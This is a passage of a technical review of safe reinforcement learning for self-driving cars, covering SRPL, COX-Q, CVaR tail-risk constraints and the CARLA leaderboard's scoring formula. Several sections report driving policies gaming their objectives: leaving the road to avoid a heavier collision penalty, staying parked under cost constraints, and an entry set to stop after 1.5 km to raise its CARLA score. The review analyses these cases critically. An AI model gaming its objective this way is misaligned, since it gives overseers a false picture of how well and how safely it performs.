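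A small network, the steps-to-cost model, learns to predict the bin from the state and outputs a list of 30 probabilities. On an open road, most of the probability should be in the last bin, and it should shift to the early bins when the car is close behind a braking lorry. The program appends the list to the observation, and the policy trains on the result with an ordinary constrained method. Both networks keep learning throughout training. The policy therefore receives the prediction at the step where the car may need to brake, whereas the danger score in Tetteh and Fleming's experiments affected the penalty only as a batch average.

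The model predicts from the same observation the policy already has, so it adds no new information about the scene. The best achievable trade-off between cost and success should therefore stay the same, and if both improve, the policy had not yet reached it.

On MetaDrive's generated roads, Mani and colleagues started from weak policies. CPO reached the destination in 9% of episodes without SRPL and 47% with it, and its total cost over training fell from 2,715 to 1,997. Three other constrained methods also improved on both measures, though success varied greatly between runs. Safety still traded off against return in two robot tasks that Mani and colleagues tested, where a stricter safety requirement reduced both failures and return, with or without SRPL.

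### Ten comparisons on recorded scenes

Keswani and Bhattacharyya drew 5,000 training scenes and 1,000 test scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, and the same numbers from nuPlan's Boston recordings. They ran the scenes in MetaDrive with traffic that reacts to the car. Each step in a collision or off the road added 2 to the safety cost. They trained five constrained methods with and without SRPL, using four random seeds. TRPO-PID adjusts the Lagrange multiplier with a feedback controller, OnCRPO alternates between raising reward and reducing cost, and P3O adds a penalty term to PPO. In the table, each arrow points from the result without SRPL to the result with it, and an asterisk marks a change with p < 0.05.

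| Method | Waymo success | Waymo cost | nuPlan success | nuPlan cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 88% → 82%* | 2.00 → 1.52* | 79% → 78% | 3.26 → 1.33 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 81% → 90%* | 2.03 → 1.54* | 72% → 66%* | 1.57 → 1.15* |
| TRPO-PID | 67% → 92%* | 1.15 → 1.22 | 52% → 71%* | 2.49 → 5.17* |
| OnCRPO | 82% → 83% | 2.61 → 1.60* | 92% → 74%* | 1.56 → 3.52 |
| P3O | 89% → 93% | 1.96 → 1.25* | 78% → 85%* | 3.24 → 2.75* |

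Success and cost both improved in four of the ten comparisons, but both changes were statistically significant in only two, PPO-Lagrangian on Waymo and P3O on nuPlan. CPO, which had made large gains on generated roads, had lower costs on both datasets but reached the destination less often. On nuPlan, PPO-Lagrangian's success rate fell six points, TRPO-PID's cost more than doubled, and OnCRPO got worse on both measures. Replaying the human drive had a cost of 0.16 on Waymo and 0.07 on nuPlan, and even the best policies had at least seven times those costs.

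Keswani and Bhattacharyya suggest that CPO's cautious updates and SRPL's warnings together make the car too conservative in complex traffic. The starting success rate may matter too. TRPO-PID started with the lowest rate on both datasets and gained the most, while OnCRPO on nuPlan started with the highest and lost the most. One would expect this if weak policies are further inside the frontier. Chance could produce the same pattern, since an unusually bad set of training runs tends to be followed by a better one.

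The reported effect sizes seem large for the differences in the table. For significant improvements, including some in tests on the other dataset, Keswani and Bhattacharyya report r = 0.65 to 0.86 for success and r = 0.70 to 0.83 for cost, where values above 0.5 are conventionally considered large. They define r as |z|/√n, where z is the standardised result of a Wilcoxon signed-rank test on paired scenes and n is the sample size. They report r = 0.85 for PPO-Lagrangian's rise from 81% to 90% on Waymo, a net gain of about 90 scenes in 1,000. Even if no scene had got worse, z would be √90, or about 9.5, and r would be only 0.30 with n = 1,000.

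An r of 0.85 is possible if n includes only the scenes whose outcome changed, for example 98 new successes and 8 new failures, and the paper probably calculated it this way. If so, r shows how one-sided the changes were but is a poor measure of how many more scenes the car completed. The test compares scenes, not training runs, so a low p-value does not mean freshly trained policies would show the same gain.

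In the two clearest successes, route completion fell even though the policies arrived more often. It dropped from 71% to 62% for PPO-Lagrangian on Waymo and from 86% to 72% for P3O on nuPlan. The measure looks unreliable here, because its standard deviation in these cases is above 1.5, which is impossible for a share between 0 and 1, and the replayed human drives on Waymo have 100% success but only 82% route completion. The drops therefore do not show that the cars made less progress, but route completion does not confirm the joint gain in cost and success either.

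When Keswani and Bhattacharyya tested each policy on the dataset it had not trained on, SRPL improved both success and cost in two of ten comparisons. In one of them, SRPL raised the success rate of CPO trained on Waymo and tested on nuPlan from 79% to 83% and cut its cost from 2.13 to 0.86. Slight random noise in the distance readings raised plain CPO's cost from about 2 to over 10, while the cost of CPO with SRPL stayed below 3.

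### Exploring under a constraint in SMARTS

A policy may also be inside the frontier because it never tried the better manoeuvre. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) addresses this with a method called COX-Q. The method is off-policy, so it also learns from stored drives by earlier versions of the policy. This reduces the amount of new data it needs, but exploration can lead the car into danger if nothing limits its safety cost.

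Optimistic exploration shifts the car's action from the policy's current choice towards one that might bring more reward. It relies on a value near the high end of several networks' estimates of the return. COX-Q first chooses the direction of the shift. If the predicted cost is within budget, it uses the direction that increases reward. If the cost is over budget, it combines the directions for more reward and less cost, then removes any part that would lower the estimated return or raise the estimated cost.

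It then sets the length of the shift. If the budget is 10, the predicted cost is 8 and each unit of shift adds 0.5, the action can shift by at most 4 units. If the cost is already over budget and the shift would raise it further, the action doesn't change.

Li, Kooij and Spaan tested COX-Q in three SMARTS scenarios in which the car overtakes on a highway, turns left at an intersection without traffic lights, or turns left at a T-junction without traffic lights. Each unsafe event added 10 to the cost and the budget was 0.01 per episode, so the policy was over budget throughout training and COX-Q relied mostly on its rule for choosing a direction. The table shows how many of 2,000 test drives per scenario ended unsafely (in a collision, off the road or in a serious rule violation), followed by the number that timed out after 60 seconds. CPPO-PID is an on-policy method, SAC-Lagrangian and CAL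 are off-policy methods, and ORAC explores optimistically without COX-Q's limits.

| Method | Overtaking | Intersection | T-junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPPO-PID | 430 / 0 | 214 / 0 | 289 / 0 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 196 / 2 | 53 / 0 | 81 / 0 |
| CAL | 193 / 1 | 24 / 1 | 36 / 17 |
| ORAC | 100 / 887 | 19 / 12 | 33 / 86 |
| COX-Q | 103 / 0 | 14 / 0 | 21 / 5 |

At both junctions, COX-Q had the fewest unsafe endings and the most drives without any failure (99.3% and 98.7%). In overtaking, ORAC was about as safe as COX-Q but ran out of time in 44% of drives, while COX-Q never did. Comparing safety costs alone would not have shown this difference. During training, COX-Q also had 48% to 69% fewer collisions and road departures than ORAC, though CAL had even fewer in every scenario.

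Each method had only one training run per scenario, so another seed could change the order, especially where the counts are close. ORAC's code was not public, and Li, Kooij and Spaan used their own version of it. COX-Q also went far over its budget. Its 14 unsafe endings at the intersection alone give an average cost of 0.07, seven times the limit, and about 5% of its overtaking drives ended in a collision. Li, Kooij and Spaan attribute the poor overtaking results to surrounding cars that change lanes instantly and without signalling.

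### What a crash should cost, and whether it should end the drive

Li, Kooij and Spaan tried several cost designs before settling on a cost of 10 each for collisions, leaving the road, driving on the wrong side and leaving the route. They describe the problems with the other designs but give no figures for them.

Many driving studies penalize a collision more than a lesser offence. In their trials, the car learned to drive off the road instead of learning to avoid the collision. Suppose the penalty is 10 for a collision and 2 for leaving the road, and the car is approaching a gap with a 50% risk of collision. Carrying on has an expected penalty of 5, so leaving the road is the better option. If both penalties are 10, leaving the road has twice the expected penalty of carrying on, and the car has a reason to learn to brake earlier.

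Giving collisions and lane departures equal costs is a training device, but it ranks harms poorly, since a driver who swerves onto an empty verge to avoid a pedestrian has done the right thing. Equal costs may not remove the loophole either. Hu and colleagues set a cost of 1 for a collision and 1 for leaving the lane, but EPO still often left the lane to avoid other vehicles. This may be because leaving the lane ended the episode in their set-up, while a collision could keep adding cost.

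Li, Kooij and Spaan also tried adding a cost for near misses, measured by time to collision or a risk field around the car. The policy learned faster at first but performed worse in the end than with the simple cost. They suspect that such measures focus learning on a few kinds of danger and discourage other solutions. Hu and colleagues got good results with a constraint that includes time to collision, so the outcome may depend on how training uses the signal.

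The remaining choice is whether an episode should continue after a failure. When Li, Kooij and Spaan let it continue, a car that had left the road often stayed there until time ran out. This filled the stored drives with useless examples and severely slowed learning. They therefore ended the episode at the first collision, road departure or wrong-way drive. Zhang and colleagues had found the opposite in MetaDrive, where stopping at the first cost made driving skills too hard to learn. Route length may explain the difference, since a car that fails early on a long MetaDrive route never reaches the rest of it, whereas the SMARTS scenarios are short.

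This choice also affects how closely success and safety are linked. If a collision ends the drive, a car that avoids one can still arrive, so the two measures tend to improve together unless the car stalls. If the drive continues after a collision, the arrival rate can rise without any drop in crashes.

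## Safe on average, unsafe in the worst episodes

Keswani and Bhattacharyya report mean costs, so a lower figure may reflect fewer brief scrapes while the worst drives stayed just as bad. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming measured the worst episodes, using small simulated robots instead of cars. None of their navigation policies kept these episodes within budget, and when they tightened the constraint, the robots stopped doing their task before the worst costs came down far enough.

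### The average of the worst tenth

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average cost of the worst share α of episodes:

CVaR_α(C) = (1/α) ∫ F⁻¹(u) du, with u running from 1 − α to 1

Here C is the cost of an episode, and F⁻¹(u) is the cost that a fraction u of episodes do not exceed. Tetteh and Fleming set α to 0.1. They estimate CVaR by running the trained policy for 100 episodes and averaging the ten highest costs. They call a policy tail-safe if that average is within the budget, which is 25 in all their tests.

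In their example, a policy has a cost of 0 in 90 episodes and 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, below the budget of 25, but the mean over its worst tenth of episodes is 100. A second policy has a cost of 10 in every episode. The plain update lowers λ equally for both because their means are the same. If the update used CVaR instead of the mean, cost minus budget would be +75 for the first policy and −15 for the second, so λ would rise for the first and fall for the second.

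Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026), in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, prove that when costs cannot be negative, CVaR is at most the mean divided by α. A mean budget of 25 therefore allows the worst tenth of episodes to average as much as 250. They also prove that an update based on CVaR never gives a weaker signal than one based on the mean, which is true almost by definition because the highest costs cannot average less than all the costs together. A designer could also strengthen the signal by lowering the mean budget, but that would still not distinguish between the uneven and steady policies.

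CVaR is an average over the worst tenth of episodes, so a policy can be tail-safe and still have an episode far over budget. For example, if a policy has a cost of 250 in one episode out of a hundred and zero in the rest, its worst ten episodes average 25, which just meets a budget of 25. Tail safety does guarantee that fewer than 10% of the tested episodes are over budget, because otherwise every episode in the worst tenth would cost more than 25, and so would their average.

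### Five standard algorithms and no tail-safe policy

Tetteh and Fleming first tested policies from five common constrained methods on three Safety-Gymnasium tasks. In PointGoal1, a simple robot has to reach a goal while avoiding hazards. PointGoal2 is a harder version of this task. In PointButton1, the robot has to press the correct button while some of the obstacles move. Each episode lasts 1,000 steps and has a new layout. TRPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS, like the methods already described, limit expected cost.

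| Task | Method | Runs | Return | Mean cost | Worst-tenth cost | Multiple of budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 4.6 |
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 4.4 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 5.4 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 4 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 9.2 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 3 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 5.6 |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 | 14.0 |
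| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 1 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 | 18.2 |
| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 | 9.8 |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 | 14.1 |

CPO on PointGoal1 has by far the lowest mean cost and is the only entry within the mean budget, so someone choosing by mean cost would pick it. But its worst tenth of episodes has a higher cost than that of SAC-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian or FOCOPS. It also barely does the task, earning about a ninth of their return.

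The other eight entries also exceed the budget on mean cost, so they can be rejected without CVaR. Only CPO is safe on average but unsafe in the tail here, though the same pattern appears in a later test on PointPush1, where the robot has to push a box. In that test, SAC-Lagrangian had a mean cost of 8, a worst-tenth cost of 76 and a return of zero. The largest multiple in the table, 18.2, comes from a single training run. The largest among results averaged over three or more runs is 14.0.

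### Four ways to tighten the constraint

A limit on the mean might be the wrong constraint, so Tetteh and Fleming tried four families of stronger ones. They tested 29 configurations on PointGoal1 and 9 on PointButton1, with one training run per configuration.

Feasibility gating uses a network that predicts whether a violation lies ahead, rather than the total future cost. At each step, the network's training target is the larger of the current violation (1 or 0) and the discounted prediction for the next state. With a discount factor of 0.99, a state ten steps before a certain violation gets a value of about 0.90. In one version, the policy is trained to increase return only where the predicted value is low enough, and everywhere else it is trained only to reduce that value. The 13 configurations differ in the threshold, the gating rule and the form of the multiplier.

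An ordinary policy also has no record of how much cost it has accumulated in an episode. Sauté RL, an earlier method, adds the remaining fraction of the cost budget to the policy's observation. This fraction starts at 1 and falls by 1/25 with each unit of cost. Once it drops below zero, the program replaces the task reward with a penalty. Tetteh and Fleming tested four combinations of budget and penalty. If the penalty is the same at every step, further violations don't lower the robot's reward once it has exceeded the budget, so nothing discourages it from letting an episode's cost rise from 30 to 300.

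The tail-driven multiplier keeps the usual estimate of expected cost but updates λ using the costs of the ten most recent training episodes, either their CVaR or their mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation. The CVaR version uses only the worst tenth of these episodes, so a single bad drive determines the next change in λ. A higher λ then penalizes expected cost more heavily everywhere, including in places where violations are always brief. One variant also draws about a quarter of each training batch from the 10% of stored steps with the highest cost, so that the networks train on more violations.

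The quantile cost critic is more selective. For each state and action, it predicts 32 quantiles of the discounted future cost, from a very good outcome to a very bad one. Training weights errors unequally. For the 90% quantile, a prediction that is too low counts nine times as much as one that is too high, which pushes the prediction up until only about one outcome in ten exceeds it. Training penalizes the policy based on the average of the highest quantiles, so the policy can learn to avoid a narrow gap between hazards without becoming too cautious in open space.

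However, discounting makes this critic less sensitive to differences between long stays in a hazard. If each step in a hazard costs 1 and the discount factor is the usual 0.99, the discounted future cost can never exceed 100. A stay of 300 steps comes to 95 and a stay of 900 steps to just under 100, although the final test counts every step in full.

None of the four families worked on PointGoal1. As the penalty on cost grew, return fell towards zero, while the worst-tenth cost stayed above about 130 and often rose. The methods with a multiplier kept a high return only when λ was close to zero, and their mean costs were then far over budget. Tetteh and Fleming repeated the tail-driven and quantile experiments on PointButton1, where return was near zero at every setting and the worst-tenth cost was still between 200 and 420.

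In these tasks, a robot that stops inside a hazard keeps accumulating cost until time runs out. When Tetteh and Fleming plotted cost over time for one policy per task, the highest-cost navigation episodes had accumulated violations over long stretches. Much of this tail therefore consists of prolonged exposure rather than sudden crashes. They suggest that return collapsed because the hazards are in places the robot has to pass, so a penalty on hazards also discourages the task, but their experiments do not isolate that cause.

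### Legged robots under a speed limit

The results were much better on four locomotion tasks, in which simulated legged robots earn reward for moving and incur a cost of 1 for every step in which they exceed a speed limit. Tetteh and Fleming mainly tested OQ-SAC on these tasks, which has three reward critics and three quantile cost critics. It explores optimistically during training, using low estimates of tail cost and high estimates of return. The penalty weight λ stays fixed at a value chosen for each task.

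They also tested a version of WCSAC (worst-case soft actor-critic), which predicts the mean and variance of future cost. It assumes costs follow a bell curve, so to limit cost in the worst tenth, it penalises the mean plus about 1.75 standard deviations. Each cell in the table gives return, then worst-tenth cost.

| Task | OQ-SAC | SAC-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian | WCSAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2868 / 0 | 3255 / 597 | 3146 / 581 | 2756 / 0 |
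| Hopper | 877 / 1.0 | 1164 / 97 | 517 / 18 | 1016 / 180 |
| Ant | 2656 / 0.9 | 2909 / 6.1 | 171 / 15 | −683 / 4.5 |
| Walker2d | 1617 / 10.7 | 1273 / 6.8 | 551 / 54 | 481 / 34 |

OQ-SAC was tail-safe in every training run on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant, and in four of five on Walker2d. On four navigation tasks, OQ-SAC, SAC-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian all failed completely. Their average returns were never above 7, and the worst tenth of episodes had safety costs between 76 and 475.

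The comparison with WCSAC is loose, because WCSAC used a λ of 5 on every task while OQ-SAC used between 20 and 30. There is also little evidence that OQ-SAC's focus on the tail made it safer. When Tetteh and Fleming had OQ-SAC penalise average predicted cost instead, it was still tail-safe in every run on HalfCheetah and Hopper, and its return on Hopper was higher. Ordinary SAC-Lagrangian became tail-safe on both tasks when they trained it with a mean budget of 10 or 5 instead of 25, although its return on HalfCheetah was then only 1,693. Those tests used one training run per setting.

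The original failures were not rare either. In one SAC-Lagrangian policy on HalfCheetah, 85 of 200 episodes had a safety cost more than ten times the budget. A method that keeps the robot from speeding in those episodes solves a real problem, but one already visible in the mean cost. Nothing worked on PointButton1, where only 6 of 200 episodes exceeded that level and the failures were closer to what people usually mean by a tail.

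### When the tail can be controlled

Tetteh and Fleming argue that training can bring a policy's worst episodes within budget when the policy often produces episodes that are both safe and high in return, because training then has plenty of good examples to reinforce. The OQ-SAC policies they examined stayed within budget in 100% of HalfCheetah episodes and 99.5% of Walker2d episodes, with typical returns above 2,900. On PointGoal2, the safe episodes had almost no return. On PointButton1, some safe episodes had a high return, but only 7% of all episodes were safe.

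It seems plausible that frequent safe episodes make the tail controllable, especially since a running robot can avoid every violation by slowing down a little, while a navigating robot may have to go around a hazard to earn any reward. But Tetteh and Fleming counted safe episodes after training, and a policy that is safe in every episode is tail-safe by definition, so the count partly restates the result. To test the explanation, someone would have to count safe episodes early in training and use the count to predict which runs succeed. Tetteh and Fleming call the pattern an association and do not claim that it is necessary or sufficient.

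They tried once to test it within a single task, by changing the number of hazards in PointGoal1 and keeping everything else about OQ-SAC the same.

| Hazards | Return | Episodes within budget | Worst-tenth cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 40.9 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | 116.2 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 82.3 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 176.9 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 397.2 |

With one, four and eight hazards, return hardly changed while the tail cost grew. The exception was the run with two hazards, where the robot earned nothing, stayed within budget in 94 of 100 episodes, and must have averaged a cost of at least 177 in the other six. No setting was tail-safe, so the test never shows the tail going from controllable to uncontrollable. The single-hazard run is a problem for the explanation, because 90% of its episodes were safe with a return of about 28, yet its tail was still over budget. A heavier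 penalty might have brought the tail within budget, but λ stayed at 0.06 throughout. Each setting had only one training run, so the order of the results could be partly luck.

The broader contrast has a similar weakness. At least one method controlled the tail in every locomotion task, but none did in any navigation task, and the two kinds of task differ in many ways besides how often episodes are safe. Most results are based on three training runs. Each run's CVaR is an average of ten episodes, so one episode with a cost of 900 instead of 100 raises the estimate by 80, more than three times the budget.

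### A better result from longer training

McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025) got a much more encouraging result on PointGoal1 in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, ORAC, which Tetteh and Fleming adapted into OQ-SAC, combines WCSAC with optimistic exploration. McCarthy and colleagues compared ORAC with WCSAC and SAC-Lagrangian, using ten training runs per method. They shortened episodes to 400 steps and set the budget to 10, or 2.5% of the steps, the same proportion as a budget of 25 in 1,000.

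SAC-Lagrangian had a return of 35.1, but its cost averaged 31.0 in the worst quarter of episodes. ORAC, trained to limit this worst-quarter cost, reduced it to 10.0, right at the budget, with a return of 32.8. WCSAC did nearly as well, with a cost of 10.6 and a return of 32.1. On PointButton1, both methods ended slightly over budget and lost more return. ORAC had a worst-quarter cost of 12.7 and a return of 11.2, compared with 36.1 and 14.6 for SAC-Lagrangian.

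The worst quarter of episodes is a milder test than the worst tenth, but that cannot explain the whole difference. Since costs are never negative, the average cost of the worst tenth can be at most 2.5 times that of the worst quarter. ORAC's worst tenth on PointGoal1 therefore averaged at most 2.5 times its budget. In Tetteh and Fleming's experiments, policies with a good return on this task averaged more than four times their budget in the worst tenth.

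Training time may matter a great deal. McCarthy and colleagues trained for 5 million steps, or 12,500 episodes. Tetteh and Fleming's usual run of a million steps, with 1,000-step episodes, has only 1,000 episodes, so the worst tenth is 100 episodes. McCarthy and colleagues also made each simulator step longer and used a different approximation of CVaR, so it is unclear which change helped most. Still, the collapse of return in Tetteh and Fleming's tests looks more like a limit of those training runs than a property of navigation. An older paper, *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk* (2023), likewise reports that two methods with CVaR constraints, including WCSAC, had fewer violations than methods that limit the mean.

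Limiting the tail makes it easier for training to get stuck, as McCarthy and colleagues show in a small maze. A short path costs 2 if a guard is absent and 20 if the guard is present, and a longer path always costs 4. With the guard present in 15% of episodes, the short path costs 4.7 on average, just inside the budget of 5, but its worst 5% of episodes cost 20, so only the long path satisfies the tail limit. SAC-Lagrangian took the short path every time. WCSAC found the long path in 60% of training runs and ORAC in 100%. When the guard appeared in only 10% of episodes, those rates fell to 30% and 80%. In its other runs, WCSAC could end up taking neither path, apparently because it overestimated the cost of the long one and stopped exploring.

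*Return Capping* (2025) uses a similar maze, in which a policy that never reaches the goal has a better CVaR than one that takes the risky shortcut. Until training finds the safe route, doing nothing can therefore be the best policy found so far. This is another way a car could learn to stay parked, even with a perfectly accurate measure of risk.

### Tail costs in driving simulators

Evidence from driving simulators is more limited. Keswani and colleagues tested their method, SL-SAC, in MetaDrive on three-section roads with moderate traffic. Like WCSAC, SL-SAC trains the policy with a quantile cost critic, but it updates the penalty weight λ from the costs of recent episodes instead of the critic's predictions, so the penalty does not stay weak if those predictions are too low early on. Each collision or departure from the road added 1 to the safety cost, and the budget was 0.1.

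Of the methods Keswani and colleagues compared, SL-SAC and WCSAC did best. Their mean costs were lower than those of the ordinary Lagrangian methods, and their returns stayed high instead of collapsing as they had in Tetteh and Fleming's navigation tests. But no method got its mean cost down to 0.1, and since CVaR is never lower than the mean, no method can have been tail-safe at that budget either. Keswani and colleagues report only mean costs for MetaDrive. They also set α to 0.5, so their method limits cost over the worse half of all drives, which is too broad a group to isolate rare events.

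In Tetteh and Fleming's MetaDrive tests, more than a tenth of episodes at every traffic level had a safety cost above 100, so the worst tenth must have averaged more than four times the budget of 25. This agrees with their navigation results, although the mean was also far over budget on the hardest level.

Several recent driving methods apply CVaR to quantities other than episode cost. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) and *Uncertainty-Aware Safety-Critical Decision and Control for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2025) train policies to raise the lowest predicted returns. If return also includes progress, a low value can mean a crash or a long wait, and an improvement in the worst returns does not show which became less common. *RiSE-Drive* (2026) uses CVaR to choose among possible paths. It scores each path under several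 predicted futures, then subtracts a penalty for how far the worst scores fall below the mean and another for how much the scores vary. This can steer the car away from a path that is usually good but occasionally terrible, but it sets no limit on the cost of a whole drive.

Requiring zero risk at every step may leave the car with no permitted action. *Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Balanced Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) therefore applies CVaR to the next step and allows a small, penalised amount of risk. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) comes closer to Tetteh and Fleming's measure. It limits the CVaR of the full, undiscounted episode cost and adds cost before a collision, which gives training an earlier signal. However, it studies robot navigation rather than road traffic.

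How well a CVaR objective works also depends on the model's risk estimates. In *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026), a simulated car on a grid can take a short route through three hazardous cells, where it crashes in about 27% of drives, or a longer safe one. A planner that minimised CVaR using a single estimate of the crash risk was unsafe until its data contained enough experience of the hazard. A planner that used a range of plausible risks never crashed. The test is tiny, but it separates too little caution from a poor risk estimate, since even a cautious planner is not protected against an outcome that its model gives zero probability.

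In driving, the usefulness of CVaR also depends on how the simulator counts cost. If a collision costs 1 and ends the drive, and nothing else adds cost, the CVaR of the worst tenth is ten times the collision rate, up to a maximum of 1, so it adds no information beyond that rate. A policy that crashes in 3% of drives has a CVaR of 0.3 whether it dents a bumper or hits a pedestrian at full speed. CVaR becomes useful when the cost reflects severity, for example through impact speed. Even then, the worst ten episodes out of a hundred are far too few to measure crashes that happen once in thousands of drives.

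## A CARLA score that rewarded stopping early

Unlike average cost and CVaR, the driving score on CARLA's leaderboard combines progress and safety in one number. Until March 2025, a car that crashed often could raise this score by stopping partway along the route. In MetaDrive, some cars stayed still after training under a cost constraint, but in CARLA the scoring formula alone made stopping worthwhile.

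### Progress multiplied by penalties

CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* give the score for one route as

driving score = R × p₁^n₁ × p₂^n₂ × …

where R is route completion in percent, n₁ is the number of infractions of the first type and p₁ is the coefficient for that type. The coefficient is 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for another vehicle, 0.65 for a static object, 0.70 for running a red light and 0.80 for running a stop sign. A car that completes its route but hits one vehicle and runs one red light scores 100 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 42. The leaderboard then averages the scores of all the routes.

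Very different drives can get almost the same score. A car that hits a pedestrian and completes the route scores 50, and so does a car that covers half the route without an infraction. A car that completes the route but runs two red lights scores 49. The collision coefficients depend on what the car hits, not its speed, so brushing against a pedestrian lowers the score as much as a fatal impact.

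### Where the score peaks

Suppose that a car commits k infractions per kilometre, all with the same coefficient p, on a route of L kilometres. Its score after x kilometres is

S(x) = 100 (x/L) p^(kx)

Each kilometre adds the same amount to the first factor, x/L, but shrinks the second by a fixed proportion. At some point the car loses more from the second factor than it gains from the first. Taking the logarithm of S and setting its derivative to zero gives 1/x − k ln(1/p) = 0, so the score peaks at

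x = 1 / (k ln(1/p))

With one vehicle collision per kilometre, k is 1 and p is 0.6, so the score peaks at about 1.96 km. On a 10 km route, a car that stops there scores about 7.2, while one that finishes the route scores 100 × 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6.

Route length doesn't affect where the peak is. This car should finish any route shorter than 1.96 km and stop at 1.96 km on any longer one. A 10 km route would be worth finishing only if the car had less than about one vehicle collision every 5 km.

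In the formula, infractions build up smoothly. If they instead happen at random at the same average rate, some drives have unusually few, which raises the average score. The average penalty factor after x kilometres is then e^(−k(1−p)x) instead of p^(kx). In the example, the peak moves to 2.5 km. Stopping there scores 9.2 on average and finishing scores 1.8, so stopping early is still much better.

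Other rules kept the penalties for stopping low. The leaderboard ends the route of a car that stays still for too long, but lists no penalty for being blocked. It applies the penalty for driving too slowly each time the car completes a quarter of the route, so a car that stops before completing the first quarter avoids it. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025), in *PlanT 2.0*, add that CARLA does not penalise a collision with another vehicle while the tested car is stationary.

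### An agent that stopped after 1.5 km

Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024) describe this flaw in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* and explain how they used it in the 2024 CARLA challenge. Their agent, TransFuser++ (TF++), drives using a camera and lidar. It learned by imitating PDM-Lite, a rule-based driver that gets the exact positions of other road users from the simulator.

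They estimated that TF++'s infractions multiplied its score by 0.43 for every kilometre it drove. The best stopping point on a 10.3 km route was therefore 1.18 km. By this formula, stopping there would score about 4.2 and finishing the route about 0.02. Because the inputs were estimates, they had the car stop after 1.5 km instead. TF++ came second among the entries that drove without a map, with a score of 5.6 and a route completion of 11.8%. The winner, CarLLaVA, scored 6.9 and completed 18.1%.

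Zimmerlin and colleagues conclude from the low completion figures that all the good entries stopped early, whether or not their designers intended it. The penalties partly support this. The penalty factor at the best stopping point is always 1/e, or about 0.37, and the three best entries they list had factors between 0.42 and 0.50. But a car that got stuck after a collision or two would have similar figures.

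They tested the effect on the 20 public validation routes in CARLA's Town13, which average 12.4 km. The table shows averages over three evaluations. They propose the normalised score as a replacement for the driving score.

| Agent | Route completion | Penalty factor | Driving score | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF++, trained on all towns | 68.5% | 0.04 | 0.96 | 4.94 |
| The same, stopping early | 11.5% | 0.43 | 5.10 | 2.27 |
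| TF++, trained without Town13 | 50.2% | 0.10 | 1.08 | 2.12 |
| The same, stopping early | 10.9% | 0.34 | 3.73 | 1.30 |
| PDM-Lite | 92.4% | 0.44 | 40.20 | 61.55 |

Stopping early raised the first agent's driving score more than fivefold, with no change to its policy. The score also failed to reflect the benefit of training on Town13. Without early stopping, the agent trained there had route completion 18 points higher, but its driving score was slightly lower because it drove further and incurred more penalties.

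Small weaknesses also lead to very low scores on the long routes, because each route contains around 100 scenarios, such as a pedestrian stepping out or a construction site blocking the lane. Zimmerlin and colleagues cut the Town13 routes into 400 short ones with a single scenario each. On these, PDM-Lite scored 99 and a basic version of TF++ scored 85. If PDM-Lite kept 99% of its score in each of 100 scenarios, it would end with about 37, close to the 40.2 it got on the full routes.

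Differences of about a point on the official leaderboard mean little. Identical agents got scores more than a point apart in repeated submissions, and some of these results left out routes because of technical problems. The winner's lead over TF++ was only 1.3 points.

### Two new formulas

The normalised driving score uses infractions per kilometre instead of their total number. In the notation of the example, it is

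100 (x/L) p^k

At a constant infraction rate, the new score rises linearly with distance, so finishing always gives the highest score. Zimmerlin and colleagues multiplied every coefficient by 0.2 to keep results in a similar range to the old ones, so the coefficient for a vehicle collision fell from 0.60 to 0.12.

CARLA chose a different solution. In its announcement of Leaderboard 2.1, CARLA acknowledged that participants had been looking for the best moment to stop, which defeated the purpose of the benchmark. Since March 2025, the penalty factor has been

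P = 1 / (1 + c₁n₁ + c₂n₂ + …)

CARLA sets the coefficient c at 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.70 for hitting a vehicle, 0.60 for hitting a static object, 0.40 for running a red light and 0.25 for running a stop sign. A larger c now means a heavier penalty, whereas in version 2.0 a larger coefficient meant a lighter one.

With one vehicle collision per kilometre, the score after x kilometres becomes 100(x/L)/(1 + 0.7x), which never falls as x grows. The table compares the formulas for the same car on the same 10 km route.

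| Formula | Stops at 1.96 km | Finishes |
|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard 2.0 | 7.2 | 0.6 |
| Normalised, original coefficients | 11.7 | 60.0 |
| Normalised, coefficients multiplied by 0.2 | 2.3 | 12.0 |
| Leaderboard 2.1 | 8.3 | 12.5 |

Finishing the route now scores higher than stopping early under every formula except the old one. Version 2.1 still gives much more credit for the early part of the route, and this car earns half of its final score in the first 1.1 km. Scores are also generally higher under 2.1 than under 2.0, and CARLA advises against comparing the two.

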